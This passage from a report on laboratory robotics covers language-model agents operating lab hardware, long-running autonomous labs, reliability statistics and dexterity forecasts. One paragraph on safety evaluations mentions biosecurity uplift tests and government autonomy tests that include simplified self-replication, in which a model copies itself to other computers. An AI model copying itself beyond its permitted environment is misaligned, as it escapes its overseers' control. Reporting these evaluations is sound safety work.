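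Opening the incubator door was harder. In Lab X, the agent first used a red label on the door to line up the gripper, and repeatedly failed to hold the handle. It eventually found that shadows were distorting its estimate of the door's angle, and measured the angle from depth readings instead. After succeeding once, it could open the door again in about three and a half minutes. In Lab Y, the agent failed the task because it could not line up the gripper reliably from its camera. It stopped before touching the door and returned the arm to its starting position without damaging anything.

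The agent succeeded in four of five adaptations, counting each task once per laboratory. This is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and the trials weren't independent, since later ones reused code from earlier ones. Oikawa and colleagues report success rates for the cap, but these come from repeating the finished program in the same place. They are evidence that the program keeps working there, but not that the agent would succeed in a third laboratory.

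People still did a good deal of the preparation. They chose equipment the arm could handle, assembled it, and in Lab X placed a printed marker that the agent used to locate the bottle. The agent used 23 to 41 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on each cap trial. As in the other hardware studies here, the team that built the system also ran the tests and chose the comparison.

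### Giving a real robot simulated experience

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether material from a simulator helps a language model control a physical robot. They had GPT-6 Astra drive a wheeled robot with two arms to an elevator and reach for the call button. This isn't a laboratory task, but a mobile laboratory robot would also have to drive up to an instrument and touch the right control.

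The model wrote its own control programs and relied on three onboard cameras. In one condition, it received only the basic controls. In another, it also received the simulator's files describing the robot's shape, joints and cameras. In a third, instead of those files, it received the recorded images, commands and joint positions from one successful simulated attempt. The team ran each condition three times from the same starting place, then ran three more trials with a record of a real attempt.

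| Material given to the model | Individual times | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controls only | 809, 432, 980 s | 740 s |
| Simulator's description of the robot | 284, 409, 351 s | 348 s |
| Record of a simulated attempt | 367, 381, 364 s | 371 s |
| Record of a real attempt | 250, 270, 360 s | 293 s |

Both kinds of simulated material roughly halved the time. All six trials that used them were faster than the fastest trial without them, which would happen by chance about once in 84 times. The real record did best on average, but two of its three trials started from other places in the lobby, so its average is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

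The model seems to have learned mainly about the robot's body. With the simulator's description, it calculated where the arm would reach and made an average of 3.7 arm and head movements, compared with 20 without the description. Link lengths are the same in simulation and reality once the joints have been calibrated, so this information transfers well. The record of the simulated attempt also led to some mistakes. In two trials the robot first moved left, as if it were still in the simulated lobby, and then had to correct to the right.

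The study provides much less evidence about contact. All 12 trials succeeded, including those without simulated material, but the real button was stiff and its light unreliable, so the operator counted a touch by the gripper's tip as success, even though the written instruction was to press the button down. The simulated material helped the robot reach the button faster, but the trials don't show whether the robot could apply enough force to press a button down, as it would have to on a centrifuge.

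Taking five to twelve minutes to touch a button is also slow. In simulation, He and colleagues cut the time for the final approach by about 30% by giving the model a short routine that made one movement and returned a new image. Reusable routines like this gradually turn model-generated motion into a ready-made skill, as happened with the incubator door.

### Safety evaluations and physical hardware

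AI developers also test their models on laboratory work because skills that help scientists could help someone cause harm. Two published evaluations linked to developers included physical laboratory robots. In both, existing software supplied the robot's basic movements, so neither tested whether a model could generate motion.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a model writes a script for a commercial liquid handler to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to the task in the documents that accompany their models. The benchmark scores the script in simulation on whether it runs and uses the right volumes, reagents and incubation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten runs, while nine human experts averaged 20%.

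The team then tried the task on a real liquid handler with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, in an experiment that SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* dates to June 2025. The model worked from the kit's instructions and webcam photographs of the robot's deck. A person told it which wells held the reagents, ran its scripts and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the intended DNA.

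Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The model did better on the real machine than in the simulated test, the reverse of the usual gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas the person at the robot kept returning errors until the script ran. The difference therefore probably comes more from how much feedback the model received than from physics. The model's most common errors were wrong names for plates and wrong commands for the gripper.

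OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the other evaluation, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to inform its risk assessments. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria, and human scientists carried them out, so the main result measures only GPT-5's planning.

In a separate pilot with a robot, a language model translated written instructions into robot actions, a vision system found the labware, and planning software worked out the movements. The robot compared the standard protocol with an improved one and found a 2.13-fold gain, close to the 2.39-fold gain that people measured. It was therefore good enough to choose the better protocol, but its plates had only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as those prepared by people. OpenAI names liquid handling, temperature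 control and the finer points of handling cells as areas to improve.

*LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether models reason and plan safely for laboratory robots. Another safety study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), uses a real laboratory but measures how much AI improves people's skills and doesn't test robots.

Published government tests of language models operating laboratory robots are harder to find. The autonomy tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cover basic precursor skills, simplified AI research and simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. None of these involves operating a laboratory robot. Governments don't publish all their evaluations, so the lack of a public result is weak evidence that nobody has run such a test.

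## Records of robots working in real laboratories

Most of the hardware trials described so far lasted minutes or hours. A few laboratory robots have worked for days or weeks, and their builders have published partial records. These are the best available evidence of how reliably a robot can perform thousands of operations in a real laboratory, but the robots avoided most of the manipulation that is hard to simulate.

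### The mobile robot chemist

In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) put an industrial arm on a wheeled base and used it to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days. An algorithm searching over ten variables used each batch of results to choose the next mixtures. The best mixtures were six times as active as the starting ones. According to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, the robot worked for 172 of those 192 hours.

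The robot mostly carried vials between eight stations and loaded them into instruments. A commercial machine weighed the powders. Pumps dispensed the liquids into vials on balances and slowed near the target, which kept the error within 0.05 mL for doses of 0.5 to 5 mL. The team also commissioned a machine to flush each vial with nitrogen and crimp a cap onto it, because no commercial instrument could do this. People supplied the vials, liquids and powders, and removed the finished samples. The software texted them when something ran low.

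The robot navigated with laser scanners, which brought its base to within 10 mm of the target and its angle to within half a degree. An error of half a degree moves the end of a fully extended 820 mm arm by about 7 mm, but placing a vial reliably required a precision of 0.5 mm. Burger and colleagues therefore fixed a small black cube beside each station. The arm touched the cube at six points to locate it, then corrected its position. In 100 tests with deliberately wrong starting positions, this located the cube to within 0.12 mm.

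The method needs no camera, so clear glass causes no trouble. Chemistry World noted that the robot could work in complete darkness.

Burger and colleagues designed the gripper around the few objects it had to hold. Indents in the fingers fitted the vials and powder cartridges, and ridges on the outside locked into the sample racks. The team had seen no failed grasps, so their software checked only whether the robot had put things down correctly.

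### What went wrong

Burger and colleagues also logged their system's faults in unusual detail. In spring 2019, while still in development, the system ran for 50 days and measured 3,180 samples. Faults took up 4.5% of that time, a little over two days. Liquid dispensing and capping accounted for 60% of the lost time and the mobile robot for 17%.

The team used camera footage of the faults to improve the software and the arm's movements. Operators also began checking for misshapen vials before loading them. By July, the error rate was 0.5%, or roughly one error every two days at the system's capacity of about 99 samples a day.

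At that rate, a run of 688 experiments would have three or four errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about 3%. The system may have improved further before the eight-day search. But operators could also clear many faults remotely by checking one of eight cameras and restarting the workflow, so a person may have occasionally stepped in from home during the eight "autonomous" days.

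The robot was much more reliable than the whole system. The team attributed three errors in 5,201 samples to the robot. During the eight-day search, each sample needed seven vial transfers. If the earlier samples needed as many, the robot made about one error per 12,000 transfers. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because the team counted problems at the loading stations separately.

By comparison, Hu and colleagues' glassware-handling robot, which had to locate each vessel by camera, failed about once in 25 attempts even in simple scenes. Much of the difference probably comes from whether a robot knows in advance where everything is.

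The robot could not detect some failures. When the team capped 64 test vials of water, one contained far too much oxygen, and its cap turned easily by hand. The robot's checks on vial placement could not have caught this fault, which appeared only when an instrument analysed the gas inside.

### Two robots and three kinds of chemistry

The 2020 system handled one type of reaction and measured it in one way. *Autonomous Mobile Robots for Exploratory Synthetic Chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to reactions that can give several products. According to Chemistry World, mobile robots operated a commercial synthesis machine and two analytical instruments, one that separates and weighs molecules and one that examines their structure by nuclear magnetic resonance.

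A program with fixed rules combined the two measurements, chose which reactions to continue, and repeated promising ones to check that the results were reproducible. Dai and colleagues tried this in three areas of chemistry, and in one the system also tested whether the molecules it had made would bind to other molecules.

This work extended the chemistry much more than the manipulation. A purpose-built machine carried out the synthesis, while the robots moved samples and operated equipment. The University of Liverpool's *AI-driven mobile robots team up to tackle chemical synthesis* claims that there is no limit to the size of the robot team and the approach could scale to the largest industrial laboratories. The study used two robots, so it provides no evidence about what would happen if twenty shared the same corridors and instruments.

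### A-Lab and the disputed materials

A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Robots mix the ingredients, bake them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. Software then plans the next attempt. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

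Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the products and concluded that none of them was new. Their main objection was that the computer predictions gave each element its own position in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions. They thought that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with shared positions. They also found that the automatic analysis of the X-ray measurements was unreliable.

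Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that *Nature* later corrected the paper. *Machine Learning-Empowered Electromagnetic Wave Absorbing Materials*, a 2026 review, still repeats the original claim of 41 new materials made "without human intervention".

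The dispute is about what the robots made, and Ceder's reply is a reasonable defence of the robotics. Mixing and baking powders around the clock is an achievement even if the product is already known. But a laboratory meant to find new materials needs the whole process to work, and software can misinterpret good data even when the robot performs every step correctly.

Sisson's account of the laboratory in 2026 also shows that it still needs human help when it runs unattended. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can often use the laboratory's cameras to try to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Sisson says the laboratory now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't say how often people have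 to intervene.

### Maholo and the Tokyo laboratory

Cell culture adds the risk of contamination, and a single experiment can last weeks. In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (2022), Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues used Maholo, a stationary two-armed robot, to turn human stem cells into retinal cells. The robot tested 143 sets of conditions chosen by an algorithm in 111 days. The best conditions scored 88% higher than the starting ones on pigmentation, a sign that the cells had developed as intended.

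*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a 2025 review, singles out the study for handling mammalian cells over a long period without contamination. This work demands consistency, because one faulty movement can ruin weeks of work, but it demands much less adaptability, because the robot works from one spot with equipment arranged around it.

The Institute of Science Tokyo opened a laboratory in April 2026 with ten robots, including a Maholo, and no human staff. According to The Straits Times' *Unmanned Japan lab opens with robots at work*, the robots transfer fixed amounts of reagents, open the doors of temperature-controlled equipment and run programmed cell cultures. The university wants to have about 2,000 robots by 2040. At a hospital in Kobe, researchers use a Maholo to culture stem cells for clinical studies.

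The coding agent in *WetRobo* failed to open an incubator door in one of its two laboratories. The task is easier for a programmed robot, because engineers can choose the incubator, fix it in place and teach the robot that particular handle. The Tokyo laboratory has opened, which is evidence that such a setup can be built, but judging its reliability will require a record of completed cultures, contaminated cultures and repairs.

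### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives language models more control. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how its several language-model agents search the literature, choose reagents, write the procedure, program the instruments and interpret the results. *Nature* published the work in November 2026.

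The agents use short software commands instead of controlling motion directly. One agent reads each instrument's documentation and turns its functions into these commands. For a machine that heats and cools samples, for example, one command sets the temperature and another starts the machine. Pipettes and robotic arms connect the instruments. When the team withheld the commands, the model wrote only an outline of a program, which the machines could not run.

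With the commands, the system could also catch mistakes in the procedure. In a test for a genetic sequence, it had the arm put lids on the tubes because they had to be closed during heating. It also detected a missing reagent transfer in its program, which would have made the instruments heat and measure empty wells. The results matched those of a manual test on the same samples.

In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded digital data as a DNA sequence, built 78 DNA strands, sequenced them and recovered the data without errors. The run took 162.9 hours and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments. According to Wu and colleagues, people only replenished reagents during the run. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese press article, gives 11,382 operations for the version in *Nature*. The two figures may come from different runs or different ways of counting.

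A run of 9,365 steps without a fatal fault is strong evidence of reliability, but if the steps were independent, it would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 3,100. That calculation also assumes that the team did not try several times and report only the run that finished. A step here means one software command, so setting a temperature counts the same as moving a tube.

Chemical errors were far more common than fatal hardware faults. When the system added one base at a time to a test strand, each addition succeeded about 97.7% of the time. At that rate, only about 63% of 20-base strands would be complete. Wu and colleagues think clumping of the magnetic beads used in the process caused most of these errors. Sequencing many copies of a strand can compensate for missing bases, but many other experiments have no similar way to compensate for errors.

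中村 points out that people still restock and maintain the system, and that it has been demonstrated only on prepared equipment and in specific experiments.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, tested them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram of protein and 27% more protein per litre than the previous best method.

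Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures over two months, or about 600 a day. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University set the earlier benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal".

The laboratory can run so many tests because each is a small variation on the same procedure, with the equipment repeating the same movements while the recipe changes. This suits a language model well, since it can explore thousands of chemical possibilities without the equipment having to handle an unfamiliar object. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* describes a similar division of labour at Ginkgo, except that scientists design the experiments and use AI to translate their designs into instructions for the robots.

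### How the robots moved and what the algorithms decided

| System | How samples moved | What algorithms decided |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot chemist | Programmed movements, corrected by touching a fixed cube | Which mixtures to test next |
| Dai and colleagues | Mobile robots carried samples between instruments | Which reactions to repeat or continue, by fixed rules |
| A-Lab | Robots moved containers between stations | Recipes, identification of products, next attempts |
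| Maholo | Programmed movements of two arms in one place | Which culture conditions to test next |
| AutoDNA | Arms and pipettes between connected instruments | Procedures, programs and schedules |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Automated laboratory equipment | Which mixtures to test next |

Learning was very important in most of these systems for choosing experiments and interpreting results, but no team attributes its record to a manipulation policy learned from demonstrations or trained in simulation. The systems' successes and failures are therefore weak evidence about sim-to-real transfer.

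Burger and colleagues simulated only the chemistry. After the search, they fitted a statistical model to the robot's results and ran the search algorithm on it 100 times from different starting points. The algorithm needed an average of 161 simulated experiments to reach 95% of the best result. These runs tested whether the search method depends on a lucky start, but not whether a robot can pick up a vial.

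Engineers removed most of the physical uncertainty from the mobile chemist's work. The robot handled one kind of vial, a fixed set of racks and a few cartridges. A machine crimped the caps, so the robot never had to turn a screw thread, and pumps replaced pouring. The soft and transparent objects that cause so much trouble elsewhere either stayed inside instruments or always sat in known places.

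*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes ADePT, a framework for rating laboratory robots on adaptability, dexterity, perception and task complexity. The systems in the table would score highest on task complexity. A seven-day DNA experiment is a very complex sequence, but each movement in it can be simple. When a general-purpose arm opens an unfamiliar bottle, the sequence is simple but the movement is difficult.

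This approach also has drawbacks. Andrew Cooper, who led the work on the mobile chemist, told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hard-wired system can take a year. Adding a station for a mobile robot is easier because it mainly requires a reference cube and programmed positions, but someone still has to set these up for each station. Ginkgo Bioworks says in *What is an autonomous lab?* that many automated systems sit unused because their builders optimised them for one or two workflows. Ginkgo sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

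### Missing failures, interventions and comparisons

Those unused machines also bias the evidence, because a laboratory whose robot kept jamming usually has less to publish than a team whose robot ran for eight days. The average laboratory robot is probably less reliable than the ones described here, though nobody can say by how much without a list of the failures.

The published records are also hard to compare because each uses a different unit. Experiments, mixtures, materials and hardware steps can't be converted into one another. Testing a mixture in one of 600 small reactions a day takes far less handling than maintaining a stem-cell culture for weeks.

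A better measure would be the average working time between interventions, with remote resets, restocking and repairs counted separately. The mobile chemist's log has nearly enough detail to calculate this, since its rate of one error in 200 samples is about one error every two days. AutoDNA's run lasted almost seven days, but the AutoDNA paper excludes restocking and reports only one cycle. If both teams had counted the same events, a laboratory could estimate how much staff time each system would need.

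There is also no proper comparison group. Burger and colleagues estimate that a person would need 500 working days to do 1,000 experiments by hand, compared with half a day to set up their robot, but nobody timed a person doing the same experiments. The half day leaves out the months of development and repair recorded in their log.

By the group's own figures, its earlier, partly automated system could do 100 experiments a day, almost exactly as many as the mobile robot. The mobile robot's advantage was that it needed less human attention and worked through weekends. Cooper told Lab Online that a well-developed robot makes far fewer mistakes than a human operator. This is plausible for thousands of repetitive transfers, but the log covers only the robot's workflow, so it cannot be used to test the claim.

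The final recipe in the protein experiment was cheaper than another laboratory's benchmark, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5 and how much from testing 36,000 mixtures. A fairer test would give a standard search algorithm and a team of scientists the same robots, reagents and number of attempts. AutoDNA's measurements agreed with those from manual tests, but that comparison doesn't show which method fails more often.

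One way to reduce the bias is to announce a trial before it begins. The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science did this in July 2026 when it opened a laboratory designed to run without human operators. *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai* (Lin, 2026) reported that the academy started a five-day validation trial and set a date for releasing the results. Setting the date in advance makes a failure harder to leave out of the record. But five days is short, because at the mobile chemist's July 2019 error rate, a system would have only two or three errors in that time. A trial with no errors would therefore not show that the system was better than the mobile chemist.

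## Forecasts of laboratory robot dexterity

Forecasts of when robots will do skilled manual work range from a few years to several decades. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about robotics, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### What would count as closing the gap

A strict definition of laboratory robot dexterity would require a general-purpose robot to complete a written protocol it has never practised, without human help, in at least 95% of attempts, in a laboratory that nobody has rearranged for it. The 95% is arbitrary, but a forecast needs some figure. Looser definitions include systems that already exist. A forecaster who allows engineers to prepare the laboratory could count the mobile robot chemist of 2020, and one who accepts a single success could count the coding agent that uncapped a reagent bottle in two laboratories.

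The forecast that "robots will be dexterous" has already come true for some tasks and is years away for others. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, graded 14 robot tasks on reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new objects and places. Roboticists they interviewed said warehouse robots already picked varied items with over 99% reliability. Inserting small objects such as keys was still at the stage of "significant limits in lab", and nobody had shown a robot doing it with unfamiliar locks. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a skill does not transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows that it does.

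### The forecasts

In October 2025, the combined forecast of Metaculus users was that a reliable and general household robot would arrive in August 2032 (Metaculus, 2024). Manifold, where users bet play money, had a market called *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* on almost the same event, with a deadline of January 2030. A newer Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, covers robots that learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000.

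Individual forecasts are further apart. Scientific American reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in March 2025 that the remaining gap was "a few-years-away problem". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, predicts a much longer wait in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

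| Date | Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Jensen Huang | Capable humanoid robots, not defined further | "A few years" |
| September 2025 | Brooks | First profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 (range April 2029 to June 2038) |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | Robot that can change a diaper | July 2041 |
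| December 2025 | Manifold market | Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | 49% |
| January 2026 | Brooks | Deployable dexterity "pathetic compared to human hands" | Still true beyond 2036 |
| April 2026 | Institute of Science Tokyo | About 2,000 robots doing almost all research tasks | By 2040 (a target) |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | General-purpose robot that learns from video, under $20,000, before 2030 | 74% |

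Only the Tokyo target concerns a laboratory, and it sets a number of robots without specifying how skilled they must be. The university could reach 2,000 robots with machines that repeat programmed movements in prepared rooms, as its current ones do. The Straits Times reports that the planned research tasks range from generating hypotheses to verifying them by experiment, but it doesn't give a success rate or a limit on human help.

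Even the two household forecasts differ. If the Metaculus range covers the middle half of the predictions, as is usual on that platform, Metaculus users put the chance that the robot would arrive before 2030 at somewhat over 25%. Two months later, the probability on the Manifold market was 49%.

Expert panels offer limited evidence about robot dexterity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median year for artificial general intelligence, but its definition covers only non-physical work. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert on the same panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The panel's scenarios combine household robots with office work and other abilities, so none of them fits the view that software will advance quickly and robots slowly.

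The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that, as of February 2026, most experts think general-purpose AI cannot perform useful tasks involving robotics, such as household work. It does not say when this might change. It credits AI systems with helping researchers troubleshoot laboratory work, which is a planning skill. The coding agent's success with the bottle cap later that year is slight evidence against a broad reading of the experts' view, although a robot that needs most of an hour for its first grasp is not yet very useful.

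### The data shortage

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument that general-purpose robots will take a long time. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the training data for a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, which is scarcer, and the largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of it.

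He sees problems with the obvious substitutes. Simulated data looks realistic, but contact depends on tiny deformations and friction that are hard to measure. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional hand movements from it. He therefore wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while doing it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages.

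The 100,000-year figure is a weak basis for predicting when robots will become dexterous. It measures how long a person would take to read the data, which is a poor guide to how much a robot would learn from a year of its own experience. Closing the gap would also take 100,000 years only if data collection never sped up. Starting from one year of data, a dataset that doubled every year would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Ten thousand robots working without a break would collect that much in ten years.

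Collecting 100,000 robot-years of data by teleoperation would take about 440,000 operator-years, if each operator worked 2,000 hours a year. Goldberg is right that most of the data has to come from robots that already do useful work. Tokyo's 2,000 robots, working around the clock, would need 50 years to collect that much, and much of their data would repeat the same few movements.

A laboratory may not need that much data. The policies that learned pouring and stirring from 50 demonstrations per task started from models pretrained on other robots' recordings. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute test, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task policies on nearly all tasks. The data shortage matters more for unfamiliar protocols and benches, where there is little evidence of success.

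Plenty of data on a narrow task does not guarantee very high reliability either. Goldberg says Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. Handling 100 million packages in 22 machine-years works out to about 520 an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%. That is good enough for parcels, but a 20-step procedure with the same success rate per step would succeed only 89% of the time.

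King also thinks that the separation between laboratory automation and AI robotics has slowed progress, and expects future laboratories to combine the reliability of automation with the flexibility of AI robotics. This approach, which is close to Goldberg's proposal, would probably produce useful robots sooner than waiting for a general-purpose one, but they would work in laboratories prepared for them.

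### Touch and robot hands

Brooks objects that companies are collecting the wrong data. In his 2025 essay he argues that learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and transmit each in a form that preserved what people need. No such technology exists for touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long.

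He also thinks the usual kind of policy is the wrong thing to learn, because it turns the latest sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Some recent results count against the strongest version of this view. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published a set of everyday challenges for humanoid robots in IEEE Spectrum. According to Rivière and Denain, the company Physical Intelligence soon had a robot put a key in a lock and turn it, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But the robot was about five times slower than a person, and the company's success rate averaged about 52% across all the challenge tasks it tried.

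The coding agent that handled the bottle cap fits Brooks's idea of a plan that sensing adjusts, since it used the load on the robot's jaws to tell a missed grasp from a firm one. One crude force reading was enough for that task, but feeling a cap cross-thread or a glass wall begin to crack may need far better sensors, which more video would not supply. The participants in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* also leave open whether today's robots are limited more by their bodies than by their software.

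Even if Brooks is right about human-like hands, his forecast is much less discouraging for a robot that handles vials, plates and racks than for one that has to use every tool made for people. He expects dexterity to improve markedly, mostly through special-purpose grippers, which he thinks could open large markets. The mobile chemist already had fingers shaped for its vials and made very few errors.

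### Better simulators and coding agents

Faster progress in simulation would weaken Goldberg's argument, since simulated recordings are easy to generate. Simulator errors can disappear suddenly, as when a single change to a size threshold stopped PhysX from throwing cans out of a basket. The transfer experiments so far suggest that better simulation would help first with rigid objects, firm grips and movements that a robot can correct as it goes. Simulators still lack good models of a needle in a septum or a stretched sealing film, and faster computers alone won't solve that problem.

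Coding agents are a more serious challenge to the data argument because they get most of their ability from language models. The agent in the two laboratories had only 15 recorded demonstrations per task. Improvements in language models should therefore make these agents better at finding objects, planning and recovering from mistakes. They help less with the last few millimetres of positioning. In the simulated keyboard tests, the best models still missed the key in more than a quarter of attempts.

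### What can be extrapolated

None of the laboratory studies described here scores the same tasks by the same rules at two dates, so there is no measured rate of improvement to extrapolate. Holson's challenges could become a benchmark for measuring that rate if someone repeated them, but the 52% is a single measurement.

A 20-step protocol succeeds 95% of the time without retries if each step succeeds 99.74% of the time. LabVLA, the policy that poured and stirred on a real bench, succeeded in 74% of attempts when objects were in new positions among clutter. To reach 99.74%, its failure rate would have to fall from 26% to 0.26%, or halve about 6.7 times. If the robot could detect every failure and retry each failed step once, a 95% success rate per attempt would be enough, and the failure rate would have to halve only about 2.4 times.

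| Failure rate halves every | Years needed without retries | Years needed with one retry and perfect checking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 4.8 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the halving time and improvement may slow down as the easy failures disappear. They also start from tasks the robot had practised on a familiar bench, so an unseen protocol in an unmodified laboratory would take longer. Even so, the ability to notice and repair mistakes brings the date forward by more than progress at twice the speed would, though it helps only with steps that a robot can repeat.

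### How many trials a reliability claim needs

A robot that has never failed may simply not have run for long. If its true failure rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small rates it is roughly

q ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, a robot's true failure rate could still be about 1%. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to rule out a higher rate rises by more than half.

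| Success rate to verify | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The robot also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

Published results rarely reach these numbers. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. That is about five failures, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2%. This is strong evidence about folding napkins, but success with one item is weak evidence of success with another. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

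Verifying the strict definition would take at least 59 complete protocols with no failures. At three hours each, that is more than seven days of continuous work. The protocols would have to differ from one another and from anything in the robot's training, since repeating one protocol would test only that protocol. Testers would also have to spread the runs over different days, because a camera knocked out of alignment affects every run until somebody notices.

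### How earlier forecasts turned out

Brooks has the longest public record, having published dated predictions in January 2018 and scored them every year since. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) reviews those that remain. He had predicted that robots able to carry a package from a van into a house would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2025 and in use no earlier than 2028. By mid-2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration. He had also predicted that robots would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028, and had seen no dependable demonstration of even one. He forecast that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. That forecast is still open.

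Brooks, who scores his own predictions, concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him pessimistic. His record is good evidence that robots reach the market slowly, but weaker evidence that he can predict dates, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2029 or never.

The forecasting platforms have shorter records. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected a machine to match a kindergartner at building with LEGO in March 2027, but their range began in April 2025, which had already passed. The Manifold market on household robots fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December. If the monthly chance had stayed constant, the probability would still have dropped to about 59% because less time remained, so the other 10 points probably reflect traders becoming more doubtful.

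Metaculus users, by contrast, later became more confident about the $20,000 robot that learns from video, moving from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The two changes are compatible, since one reason listed for the rise is that many robots already cost less than $20,000, and the question's title doesn't specify a success rate.

Brooks's one large miss in the other direction was failing to foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. He calls that a very high rate for any complex technology. Tokyo's target of going from 10 robots in 2026 to 2,000 in 2040 requires growth of 46% a year for 14 years. The target is possible because a university can buy robots more easily than a company can launch rockets, and it starts from a very small number. Finding useful work for each new robot, and people to repair it, is likely to be harder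 than buying it.
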